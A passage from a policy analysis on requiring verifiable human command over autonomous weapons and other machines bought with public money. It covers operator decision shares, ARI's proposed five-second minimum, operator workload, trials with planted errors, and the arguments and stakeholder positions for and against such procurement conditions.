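The operator's share is 0 if she always follows the label, since the label then leaves no uncertainty about her decision, and 1 if her decisions have no connection with it. Suppose the software labels half of all objects as targets and she departs from the label 2 per cent of the time, equally often in each direction. Then H(Z) is 1 and H(Z|Y) is 0.14, so her share is 14 per cent. If she departs from the label 10 per cent of the time, her share rises to 47 per cent.

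Douer and Meyer applied the formula to a simplified autonomous weapon whose operator is rational and knows how good the software is. Her share fell below 20 per cent when the software was more than twice as good as she was at telling targets from similar objects, and was close to zero when it was more than three times as good. She could veto any attack but would still contribute almost nothing, because she would nearly always be right to follow the software.

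These results assume that the operator and the software's designers weigh mistakes the same way. If the operator cares far more than the designers about hitting civilians, she relies less on the software, and her share can reach 40 to 50 per cent even when the software is three times as good. The model gives the same results whether the weapon waits for her approval or attacks unless she objects. But the model ignores time, and an operator watching fifty drones may not have time to object.

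A high score doesn't prove good judgment, since an operator who decided every attack by tossing a coin would score 1. The formula also averages over all decisions, so refusing one strike on a full bus would hardly change the score. The score would be a poor pass mark in a contract, but it can help designers see when a person has something to add. Douer and Meyer conclude that people contribute significantly only if they have information the machine lacks or choose better than it does. An operator may therefore benefit more from a second camera, or a radio report from troops near the target, than from another approval button.

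### A five-second minimum

ARI wants Congress to guarantee the operator at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Operational commanders could waive the rule when a mission required it, but Congress would have to be told. Defensive systems that must respond without delay would be exempt.

According to ARI, people need at least about three seconds to form even a minimal understanding of a situation, and their understanding keeps improving until about seven seconds. ARI cites a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars and a Canadian defence report on telling friend from foe. A driver who looks up from her phone has to find the other cars and judge the gaps between them. A drone operator may have to decide whether the men beside a lorry are soldiers, and if the image is poor, she might not be able to tell even in a minute.

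ARI's account of the Patriot also implies that its own figure of five seconds is too short. ARI argues that an operator with ten seconds or less cannot process a recommendation and override it, so the difference between manual and automatic modes becomes meaningless. The Patriot would probably qualify for the exemption for defensive systems anyway, so the rule might not have applied to ARI's main example.

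ARI itself calls five seconds the lower limit of what might work, and says operators also need training, clear displays and commanders who expect them to question the machine. It cites research showing that automation bias gets worse as time gets shorter, but the evidence is mixed. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, suggests that the effect of time pressure depends on the task.

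The evidence therefore supports a minimum, but it doesn't show that five seconds is right for every weapon. Such a rule would still prohibit a design that gives the operator one second, and Congress could see from the waivers how often commanders wanted less time.

The law would also have to specify what happens when the five seconds run out. ARI wants a person's approval to be the norm, but a weapon could wait out a minimum delay and then fire unless somebody objected. An operator who was looking at another screen would then count as having decided to fire. The rule should treat no response as a refusal, and the clock should start when the operator sees the target, not when the sensor detects it.

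### How many operators fifty drones need

If fifty drones each need a five-second decision once a minute, they require 250 seconds of operator attention every minute. One operator can provide at most 60 seconds, so the unit needs at least five operators (250 ÷ 60 ≈ 4.2).

Even five operators would spend 83 per cent of their time on approvals, without a pause to read a message or look at a map. The table shows how the number of operators needed grows if decisions take longer or if operators spend only half their time on approvals.

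| Time per decision | Operators with no other work | Operators at half their time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 5 | 9 |
| 10 seconds | 9 | 17 |
| 30 seconds | 25 | 50 |

These figures are based on requests arriving evenly, but drones that reach a target area together will send their requests together. If all fifty send requests at once, each of the five operators has a queue of ten. The last request in each queue waits 45 seconds before the operator looks at it, and the target may have moved by then.

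One operator in charge of all fifty would have 1.2 seconds for each request. Under a five-second rule, she could handle at most twelve drones at this rate. The proposal's main effect might therefore be to limit the size of swarms, and it would conflict with any programme that gives points for more drones per operator. A company could still offer larger swarms if its drones sent fewer requests, for example by grouping several vehicles into one request. Testers would then have to check that the operator looks at each vehicle.

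### Operator trials with planted errors

A buyer can test supervision much as it tests a warhead. Suppose an army wants software that proposes targets to drone operators. Operators from the units that will use it would run simulated missions at the real controls and at wartime speed. Most of the proposals would be correct, but the testers would plant some errors, such as an ambulance labelled as a troop carrier. The operators would know that errors were possible but not when to expect them.

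ARI would require companies to document an AI system's known failures and unsuitable uses before they receive a contract. Testers could use that document to choose the errors.

The scoring can follow Kahn and colleagues, who counted right and wrong responses separately for right and wrong advice. The rate of correct refusals is the share of wrong proposals that operators refuse. The contract also needs a minimum rate for approving correct proposals, because an operator who refused every proposal would refuse all the wrong ones but be useless in battle.

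If the operators refuse all 59 planted errors, testers can claim with 95 per cent confidence that they would approve fewer than 5 per cent of such errors. The calculation is the same as for unordered strikes, and the result likewise holds only for the kinds of error in the trial. Operators who approved 8.3 per cent of planted errors, the rate at which the cadets switched to wrong advice, would have only a 0.6 per cent chance of passing. If no crew can pass, the army has learned that it can't rely on operators to catch the software's mistakes, and it has to improve the software or restrict the targets.

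Planted errors should be rare, because earlier research cited by Kahn and colleagues found more automation bias with consistently accurate systems than with systems of varying accuracy. More accurate software can therefore make its supervisors worse at catching the errors that remain. If one proposal in twenty is wrong, a test with 59 errors requires 1,180 proposals, which testers should divide among many operators.

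Testers should also run the missions with the operators alone and with the software alone. Green would adopt an algorithm only if tests suggest that it improves people's decisions, and the comparison with operators alone tests this. The comparison with software alone shows whether the operators prevent enough bad strikes to justify the delay they add.

The controls should make refusing a strike take no more effort than approving it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, in which people corrected an AI's wrong suggestions less often when doing so took extra effort. The second Patriot incident also suggests a test in which operators prepare a weapon without firing it and explain what each command will do.

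The contract can also limit the number of requests each operator receives per minute. The trial should run at that limit and then above it, to check that the extra drones do not fire while waiting.

Operators' opinions are useful but can't replace these measurements. *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025) includes a questionnaire for people who had supervised simulated drones in a search for missing persons, about how much the drones' alerts and an AI agent's ratings of those alerts had helped them. But an operator can find the ratings helpful and still follow a wrong one.

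Training probably helps, as the cadets' results suggest, but Green cites research in which it did not eliminate automation bias. Directive 3000.09 already requires the services to certify that operators have been trained. A buyer could also require those operators to pass the trial, and to repeat it after major software changes. Commanders could plant errors in routine exercises to see whether vigilance declines. This would reveal more than counting how often operators overrule the software, since a low count may only mean the software is good.

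A hospital could run a cheaper version of the trial for a delivery robot, using a few wrong medicines and a blocked corridor. M-25-21 and Article 14 of the AI Act both call for human oversight, and the trial would give the hospital evidence of whether its nurses can provide it.

### Tasks that leave no time

Operators are slow and often follow the machine anyway, but Green explicitly rejects the conclusion that they should be removed. Many of the failures come from choices a buyer can change, such as too many drones per operator, a screen that makes refusal awkward or a command with a hidden effect. Removing the operator would leave the software's errors in place with nobody to catch them.

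Some tasks, contrary to Green, leave no time for careful judgment however good the design is. A better screen won't help much when a missile is four seconds from a ship. Douer and Meyer warn that designers may keep people in advanced systems merely to satisfy regulations, and that those people may then take the blame for outcomes they barely influenced. For weapons that must fire within seconds, the decision that matters is made earlier, when an officer switches on the automatic mode and sets its limits. Testers can examine that decision too, for instance by sending a simulated airliner towards the ship and seeing whether the officer restricts the mode in time.

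But a buyer should only accept that there is no time if the threat sets the deadline, as an incoming missile does. A drone circling over a parked lorry can often wait several minutes. If its operator has only 1.2 seconds to decide, it is because someone assigned her fifty drones.

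## The arguments for and against a requirement

The army that gave one operator fifty drones could have hired more operators or bought drones that sent her fewer requests. Governments can leave such choices to each buyer or set a rule for all of them.

The rule would allow public money to pay for a machine only if certain of its actions are under verifiable human command. A person can give the order in advance, so the rule doesn't automatically require someone to approve each action, although many critics assume it does.

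### The case for a requirement

The argument has four premises:

1. Public buyers influence what companies build.
2. For some actions, human command prevents harm or preserves responsibility.
3. Buyers can specify human command and check it at an acceptable cost.
4. Existing law and voluntary practice do not secure it.

Anke Allenhöfer, lead counsel at a defence technology company, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* (2026) that buyers can influence how military AI is designed. The institute, at the US military academy at West Point, publishes such articles without endorsing them. Allenhöfer says that engineers settle a system's architecture, training data and means of human oversight early, and that later changes are difficult and expensive. She argues that companies will pay for safeguards at that early stage only if buyers consistently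 reward them. If several large buyers used similar criteria, she expects manufacturers to apply them to everything they sell, much as EU rules have changed products sold outside Europe.

A manufacturer could instead build two versions of a drone, one with a lock on the warhead for buyers who demand it and one without for everyone else. Goussac and Boulanin also warn that when armed forces work closely with suppliers, industry may end up shaping the military's requirements. A government that insists on a lock still gets locked drones for its own forces, so neither point defeats the premise. But both make a change in the world market much less certain, and Allenhöfer predicts that change without giving an example of it.

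Human command can prevent harm when a person notices something that the software never learned. ARI gives the example of Maven, the Pentagon's software for finding objects in aerial images. Its early training images came from the American war in Afghanistan. It was not useful when the Pentagon wanted to track refugees in Ukraine after Russia's invasion, and developers had to add images of Ukraine. An enemy can also cause such failures on purpose. Researchers have caused image-recognition software to misread a stop sign as a speed limit sign by putting tape on it, a mistake few drivers would make.

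However, people often approve whatever the machine proposes, and an order given hours earlier can't correct a misidentification. Preventing harm is therefore a good reason for human command only where the person has time to check or has information the machine lacks. Responsibility is easier to preserve, because a recorded order shows who set the limits, even if that person never saw the target. Green's worry that agencies will blame the operator still applies, but the record can also protect her by showing that the drone left the limits she had set.

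Before anyone can check human command, the buyer has to define what needs a human order. Conn and colleagues doubt that the term "autonomous weapon" helps. They argue that designers can add autonomous functions to almost any weapon, so autonomous weapons don't form a class that governments can meaningfully regulate. They also find it hard to say when a collection of automatic parts turns a human-controlled weapon into an autonomous one.

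This is a strong objection to a rule about autonomous weapons in general, but it supports a rule about particular actions. Conn and colleagues want governments to assess each capability separately. They contrast a robot's route planning, which is generally uncontroversial, with facial recognition that identifies human targets. They propose a public database of capabilities and their known risks. Each system's developer would also keep a mostly secret database of who is responsible for each capability, from research through procurement to use. A buyer could look up the capabilities marked as high-risk and require a human order for each.

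A lock on the warhead would not prevent some kinds of harm. Conn and colleagues point out that software that only advises commanders may lead to many more civilian deaths, even though people remain in charge. CSIS would count such software as part of the weapon. But the software has no arming circuit to lock, so a buyer would have to rely on trials with operators, which are harder to design and interpret than tests of a lock.

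The cost also depends on whether the government has staff who can do the checking. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), the Pentagon's Responsible AI Division received permission in 2023 to hire ten people. By February 2026 it had filled three posts and was unlikely to fill the rest. A government with affordable tests may still accept suppliers' paperwork because it has nobody to run the tests.

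These staffing figures come from a 14 October report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The report also gives evidence that voluntary practice falls short. The GAO surveyed ten officials working on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Some of the ten projects identify targets automatically. Four officials said their projects' requirements did not follow the department's 2021 principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, noted that the principles come from a memo and are not a formal instruction.

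Ten projects are too few to support a general claim. Even in a random sample, four out of ten would be consistent with a true share between about 12 and 74 per cent. Most of the teams had taken at least first steps to follow the principles, and some projects were still at an early stage. The principles also cover much besides human command, so a team could break one of them and still build a drone that acts only on a human order.

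Binding policy has gaps too. In its 2023 review of Directive 3000.09, Human Rights Watch points out that the directive covers only the Pentagon, not the CIA, the police or border agencies. The 2023 edition also changed the definition of an "unintended engagement", which testing should help to avoid. The old definition covered damage to people or objects that operators had not meant to target, while the new one covers only force used against them. On Human Rights Watch's reading, if a drone hit the right truck and the blast destroyed the water main beneath it, the damage to the water main would have counted under the old definition but not under the new one. A Pentagon official told campaigners that the change was supposed to broaden the definition.

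Defenders of the current rules can correctly answer that the law of war binds every commander and that the directive requires serious tests. But the directive doesn't prohibit any particular weapon, as Michael Horowitz told Breaking Defense and other reporters when it was released, so the Pentagon can still approve one that gives its commander very little control.

### Jamming and speed

Opponents of a requirement argue that jamming and the speed of combat make human approval unworkable, that rivals will not wait, that a reliable machine may make fewer mistakes than a tired person, that extra conditions drive away small suppliers, and that commanders are already responsible for how the systems are used.

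Even ARI calls jamming the strongest operational argument for removing people. A drone that needs an answer from its operator becomes useless when the link fails. Goussac and Boulanin add that China's military strategy is to attack weak points in American systems, including satellite and other communication links. The United States could therefore expect heavy jamming in a war with China.

ARI replies that nobody can recall a drone without a link when it makes a mistake. It quotes Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who writes on autonomous weapons, as pointing out that people can stay in charge of a weapon by authorising its targets, without having to steer it, and that this often causes little delay.

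People can also authorise a target before the jamming starts. Suppose an army launches 100 drones and 40 lose their link on the way. If a person must approve each strike at the last moment, all 40 missions fail. If an order before launch can cover a described target, and 30 of the 40 drones find that target at the location given in the order, only 10 fail. Opponents can reply that those 10 missions matter, and that commanders will avoid such losses by writing looser orders, until "any vehicle in the valley" counts as a description. Looser orders are a serious risk, and a buyer can reduce that risk only by specifying how precise an order has to be.

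Speed is a problem mainly for defensive weapons, and even committed supporters of human control are open to exceptions for them. ARI's five-second rule has an exemption for them, and Human Rights Watch accepts that the directive's exception for local defence against objects such as incoming missiles "may be legitimate".

### Rivals who will not wait

The Pentagon now treats delay as a danger. On 28 September Hegseth signed a memo on defences against drones that told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment, and required any official who rejects a request to sign an explanation (ExecutiveGov, *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*). The targeting manual approved in April goes further. Bloomberg reports that it cites rivals' progress in AI as one reason American forces may need complete autonomy.

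Several remedies in the September memo also offer a good answer to this argument, because they speed up reviews without abolishing them. The armed services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk. Officials must use test results from other agencies, and lawyers should finish weapon reviews within ten days of receiving the information they need. Buyers could handle proof of human command similarly. One laboratory would examine an interlock design once, and every service would accept the result for drones that connect it to the warhead in the same way.

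The first examination would still take time, and a rival that skips it may field its weapon sooner. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026), a summary of Memorandum 11, notes that faster adoption has historically meant less accountability, and vice versa. The memorandum rests on the assumption that agencies can work on speed and safety in parallel. This is plausible if a company includes an interlock from the start, since testers can examine it while engineers finish the rest of the drone, but much less plausible if the army asks for one after the drone is ready. Competition with rivals is therefore a better argument against adding conditions late than against setting them early.

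### Machine mistakes and human mistakes

Machines don't tire, and some do better than people at narrow tasks. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, has published crash data in which its cars cause fewer injuries per mile than human drivers on comparable roads. In the Vincennes case, the ship's combat system correctly showed the Iranian airliner climbing, but the crew took it for an attacking fighter. If a weapon misidentifies fewer targets than its operator, a rule that puts the operator in charge might lead to more deaths.

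But that conclusion assumes that the operator replaces the software. If a drone can strike only when its software recognises a target and the operator gives an order, she can prevent strikes but can't add any. For example, if the software proposes 1,000 strikes and 10 are wrong, an exhausted operator who stops only two of those 10 leaves eight wrong strikes instead of 10.

The Vincennes crew could attack an aircraft based on their own mistaken identification. A buyer worried about such cases could require confirmation from the software as well as a person's order, though crews would probably want to be able to bypass the software check in an emergency.

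If the same operator also rejects 50 correct strikes, the enemy guns she spares may kill soldiers on her own side. Trials can measure whether she prevents more harm than she causes, which will vary from weapon to weapon. They should also measure how widely mistakes spread, because a tired operator may misjudge one bus, while a fault in recognition software affects every drone that uses the software.

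The comparison could also come to favour machines simply because people lose practice. According to Liang, the Senate committee's defence bill includes a proposal by Mark Kelly and Tom Cotton, a Republican, to assess how using AI affects soldiers' essential skills. If those skills decline, operators who can usefully check the software today may not be able to in ten years.

### Small suppliers

Goussac and Boulanin report the industry's complaint that cumbersome procedures deter technology firms from defence work and slow their software development. Palantir and Anduril, two American defence technology companies, told a British parliamentary committee that AI firms measure product timelines in weeks or months. The complaint has more force for small firms than for these two, because a test costs about the same however many drones a firm sells.

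The trials described earlier need 299 drones, worth about $1.6 million. That is 3.5 per cent of an order for 8,500 drones but 60 per cent of an order for 500. A start-up would have to find the money before the trials, even if it could sell most of the drones afterwards.

Vague conditions may deter small firms more than strict conditions do. Goussac and Boulanin argue that without clear expectations, suppliers face repeated requests for documents and may have to redesign a finished product. The reaction to the 2023 edition of Directive 3000.09 gives this view some support. The text grew from 15 pages to 24 and gained a full-page flowchart of decisions, yet advocates and experts told Breaking Defense that the new version was more helpful to officials working on robotic weapons. However, it imposed no major new limits, so the example shows the value of clarity but does not show that firms will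 welcome a new condition.

Differences between buyers' standards add to the burden. According to a comparison by The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, the United States requires appropriate levels of human judgment, Britain requires "appropriate human oversight", and NATO requires appropriate judgment and care with clear human responsibility. A start-up that sells to all three may have to prepare three sets of evidence for the same drone, so a shared test would help it more than an exemption from one country's rule.

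Even with clear guidance, firms would still have to pay for trials, so the objection stands unless buyers help with the cost. Buyers could purchase the test drones, lend firms a test range, supply a standard interlock or pay part of the testing bill, as the European Defence Fund does. Without such help, some small firms will probably stay away.

### Responsible commanders

Opponents of a new requirement can argue that someone is already responsible for every attack. When the Department of Defense announced its 2023 directive, it stressed that the people who authorise, direct or operate autonomous weapons must already use appropriate care and obey the law of war.

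A commander can take appropriate care only if she knows how the weapon will behave, and she depends on the supplier and the testers for that knowledge. After an attack, investigators also have to establish which officer gave which order. No outsider could establish this for the Kargu-2 drone in Libya, whatever legal duties its users had.

Opponents may answer that military courts have convicted people for unlawful attacks without cryptographic logs, and that a log is useless in a country that doesn't want to prosecute. Both points are true, so a procurement rule can't guarantee justice. But neither is a reason for a buyer to refuse evidence that would help an honest investigation.

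### Approval of each action and human command in general

Several of these objections are much weaker against a requirement for human command than against a requirement that a person approve each action, because a commander can give orders in advance.

| Objection | Against approval of each action | Against any requirement for human command |
|---|---|---|
| Jamming | Strong, since no approval can arrive | Weak if an earlier order describes the target |
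| Speed | Strong for threats that arrive in seconds | Weak, since an officer can switch on a defence and set its limits |
| Rivals | Moderate, since approvals limit how many machines one person can run | Moderate for late conditions, weak for early ones |
| Machines may err less | Moderate, since operators refuse some correct strikes | Weak, since the machine can still identify the target within the limits |
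| Small suppliers | Strong unless the buyer helps to pay for trials | Strong unless the buyer helps to pay for trials |
| Responsible commanders | Weak | Weak, since responsibility and evidence of it are different things |

Orders given in advance avoid the problem of jamming because nobody has to look at the target at the moment of attack, but for the same reason they are worse at preventing mistakes. Someone who wants human command mainly to protect civilians may therefore insist on approval at that moment wherever time allows, while someone who mainly wants to know who is responsible can accept an earlier order.

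### Four possible rules

A government can choose among four rules, and each depends on different premises.

| Rule | What has to be true | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| No special condition | Existing law and practice are enough, or a condition would do more harm than good | Investigators may never learn who ordered an attack |
| Scored criterion | Buyers influence design, evaluators can grade the evidence, and human command is worth some loss of price or performance | A bid can win without any evidence |
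| Pass-or-fail condition for force against people and other grave actions | All four premises of the case for a requirement hold for the listed actions | Officials have to decide what goes on the list |
| Universal condition | All four premises hold for everything a machine does | It would slow or stop many useful machines |

Opponents of a requirement can accept that buyers shape what companies build. They only have to show that commanders' existing duties and ordinary tests make a requirement unnecessary, or that its delay and cost outweigh its benefit. The GAO's findings are evidence against the claim that voluntary practice is enough, though the survey is too small to refute it.

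Scoring makes sense if buyers can reasonably trade human command against other qualities, as in the two-bid example. It suits features that come in degrees, such as how clearly a screen shows an operator which order a drone is following. It is a poor fit for the lock itself, because a drone that doesn't obey anyone can make up the lost points with a low price.

A pass-or-fail condition is justified only if human command is so valuable for the listed actions that no gain in price or accuracy could make up for its absence. This claim is easiest to defend for force against people. It may also hold for irreversible actions that could kill or badly injure someone, such as a hospital robot releasing a powerful drug or a machine opening a floodgate above a village.

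Officials would have to define which strikes the requirement covers, and this is hard. The European Defence Fund's phrase "strikes against humans", for example, may or may not include an attack on a crewed tank. Covering any strike likely to kill someone would avoid that dispute, but the requirement would apply to nearly every attack drone. Officials would then have to let operators give orders in advance or accept that the drones would be useless when jammed.

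Requiring human command of every autonomous system is either impractical or fairly modest, depending on what the rule demands. A hospital robot would be useless if a person had to order every movement. If the hospital only had to name the person who set the robot's tasks and speed, the rule would be easy to meet and would still prevent the robot from being run by scheduling software that nobody in particular controls. A government could require a named person for every machine and laboratory tests only for grave actions.

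### Three proposals for buyers

Goussac and Boulanin recommend that states adapt their buying procedures to implement legal duties and promises about responsible AI, publish clear expectations for suppliers, and discuss military procurement in international talks. The expectations for suppliers would include acceptable error rates, confidence thresholds, documents and test methods.

None of the recommendations requires human command, but a government would need to carry out most of them before it could enforce such a requirement. Goussac and Boulanin also want buyers to ask whether they need AI for a task and whether another approach would achieve the same result. Earmarking money for autonomous systems largely decides this in advance.

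Allenhöfer's Lieber Institute article comes closer to a rule that a contracting officer could use. Compliance with the law of war, broken down into verifiable criteria, would be a mandatory condition for bidding. Bidders would earn points for explainability, traceability, robustness and auditability. After the award, the contract would oblige the manufacturer to accept repeated legal reviews and make any changes the buyer required. This would help when software updates make old tests unreliable.

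Human command appears in neither her list of mandatory conditions nor her list of criteria that earn points. A buyer could add it to the mandatory conditions as a verifiable criterion, but would then have to make traceability and auditability mandatory too. If those only earn points, a drone with no record of its orders can still win the contract, and nobody could check afterwards whether it had met the condition on human command.

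ARI proposes that Congress require AI systems to pass a certification before the Pentagon awards a contract. Companies would have to demonstrate privacy, robustness, oversight, verification and explainability. Each certified system would come with a model card, a standard document describing the system's training data and any gaps in that data, the conditions in which testers have validated the system, its known failures and the uses it is unsuitable for. With a card for the early version of Maven, buyers might have known not to rely on the system in Ukraine.

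The proposal's main strength is its timing. ARI argues that conditions become harder to impose once buying begins, because programmes gain political supporters and armed forces come to depend on weapons already in service. The proposal's weakest element is its explainability standard. ARI itself describes neural networks as black boxes that even their designers may not understand. Certifiers who applied the standard strictly might have to reject most of the systems the Pentagon wants, but accepting a well-written explanation as sufficient would leave the standard with little effect. "Oversight" also needs a definition, since a supervisor with a stop button might count as oversight even if no one had ordered the machine to act.

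### Who rewards autonomy

The Pentagon does more to favour autonomous systems than the other public bodies discussed here. Its office for unmanned systems will recommend how to shift money towards them and test a buying process based on rapid testing and fielding, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The armed services will still spend most of the money, so they could apply their own condition. The European Commission reserves some defence research money for autonomy but doesn't give proposals points for it. The White House has told civilian agencies to adopt AI faster but hasn't told them to prefer robots that need fewer people.

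Weapon makers gain from earmarks for their products, but much of their lobbying concerns how quickly the government buys. Goussac and Boulanin report that in 2024 Palantir and Anduril began to assemble a consortium to challenge the established contractors and promised the government a more efficient way to buy weapons.

Neither Human Rights Watch's 2023 review nor ARI's paper takes a position on whether bids should earn points for autonomy, although ARI's paper describes at length what autonomy can do for an army. Both organisations are mainly concerned with what a weapon may do after purchase.

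### Who wants human control

Pentagon officials say they want people in charge, but they resist rules that would require approval of each strike. Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, said when it announced new AI targeting tools that a planned network of AI agents would keep "human judgment at the center of every targeting decision", Bloomberg reported. Under the current directive, systems need only be designed to allow appropriate human judgment. The European Commission does not fund lethal autonomous weapons that strike people without the possibility of meaningful human control. American civilian agencies must provide human oversight of high-impact AI.

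Anduril's founders have defended autonomous weapons while accepting some human role. Palmer Luckey told CBS in 2025 that there was no moral high ground in a land mine that can't tell a school bus from a Russian tank. He also said the company's weapons have a kill switch. A kill switch is a form of control, but it does not prove who ordered an attack, and one that works by radio fails under jamming. Another founder, Trae Stephens, said in 2024 that he wanted an accountable person involved in every lethal decision. The company said he meant that someone should be answerable, not that a person must always make the decision.

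This is close to human command given in advance. Brandon Tseng, a founder of the drone company Shield AI, went further the same year, saying that nobody, including Congress, wanted weapons that make the final decision to kill. None of these remarks commits either company to a contract condition or to outside tests. But a company that already believes in having an accountable person should find it fairly easy to accept a rule requiring a signed order.

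Human Rights Watch wants American law to include the bans and requirements for meaningful human control that campaigners seek in a treaty, and to apply them to the whole government, not only the Pentagon. This goes further than a pass-or-fail condition on purchases, because the group would still find an autonomous weapon that targets people unacceptable even with a signed order.

The British group Article 36 also favours such a treaty, and published Turek's paper welcoming the European fund's exclusion. ARI asks for less. It would allow fully autonomous attacks as exceptions, but wants the burden of justification to fall on those who would remove people rather than those who would keep them.

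Support for a hard condition extends beyond campaign groups. *Trump's AI mandate*, an opinion piece in the conservative Washington Examiner, argued in the week of the new directive's deadline that hard-coding human control would do more good than defining killer robots.

In October 2022, six robot makers, including Boston Dynamics and China's Unitree, promised in an open letter not to arm their general-purpose mobile robots or help others to do so. They objected to arming these robots whether a person controls them or they act alone, so proof of human command would not address their concern. They said they did not object to existing technologies that governments use for defence and law enforcement.

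The letter takes no position on the arguments for autonomy or on conditions for public contracts. The companies also promised to review their customers' plans when possible, but that gives them little control over a robot that a customer has resold. A fire service that buys a robot could do more by prohibiting anyone from arming it, both in the purchase contract and in the terms of any later sale.
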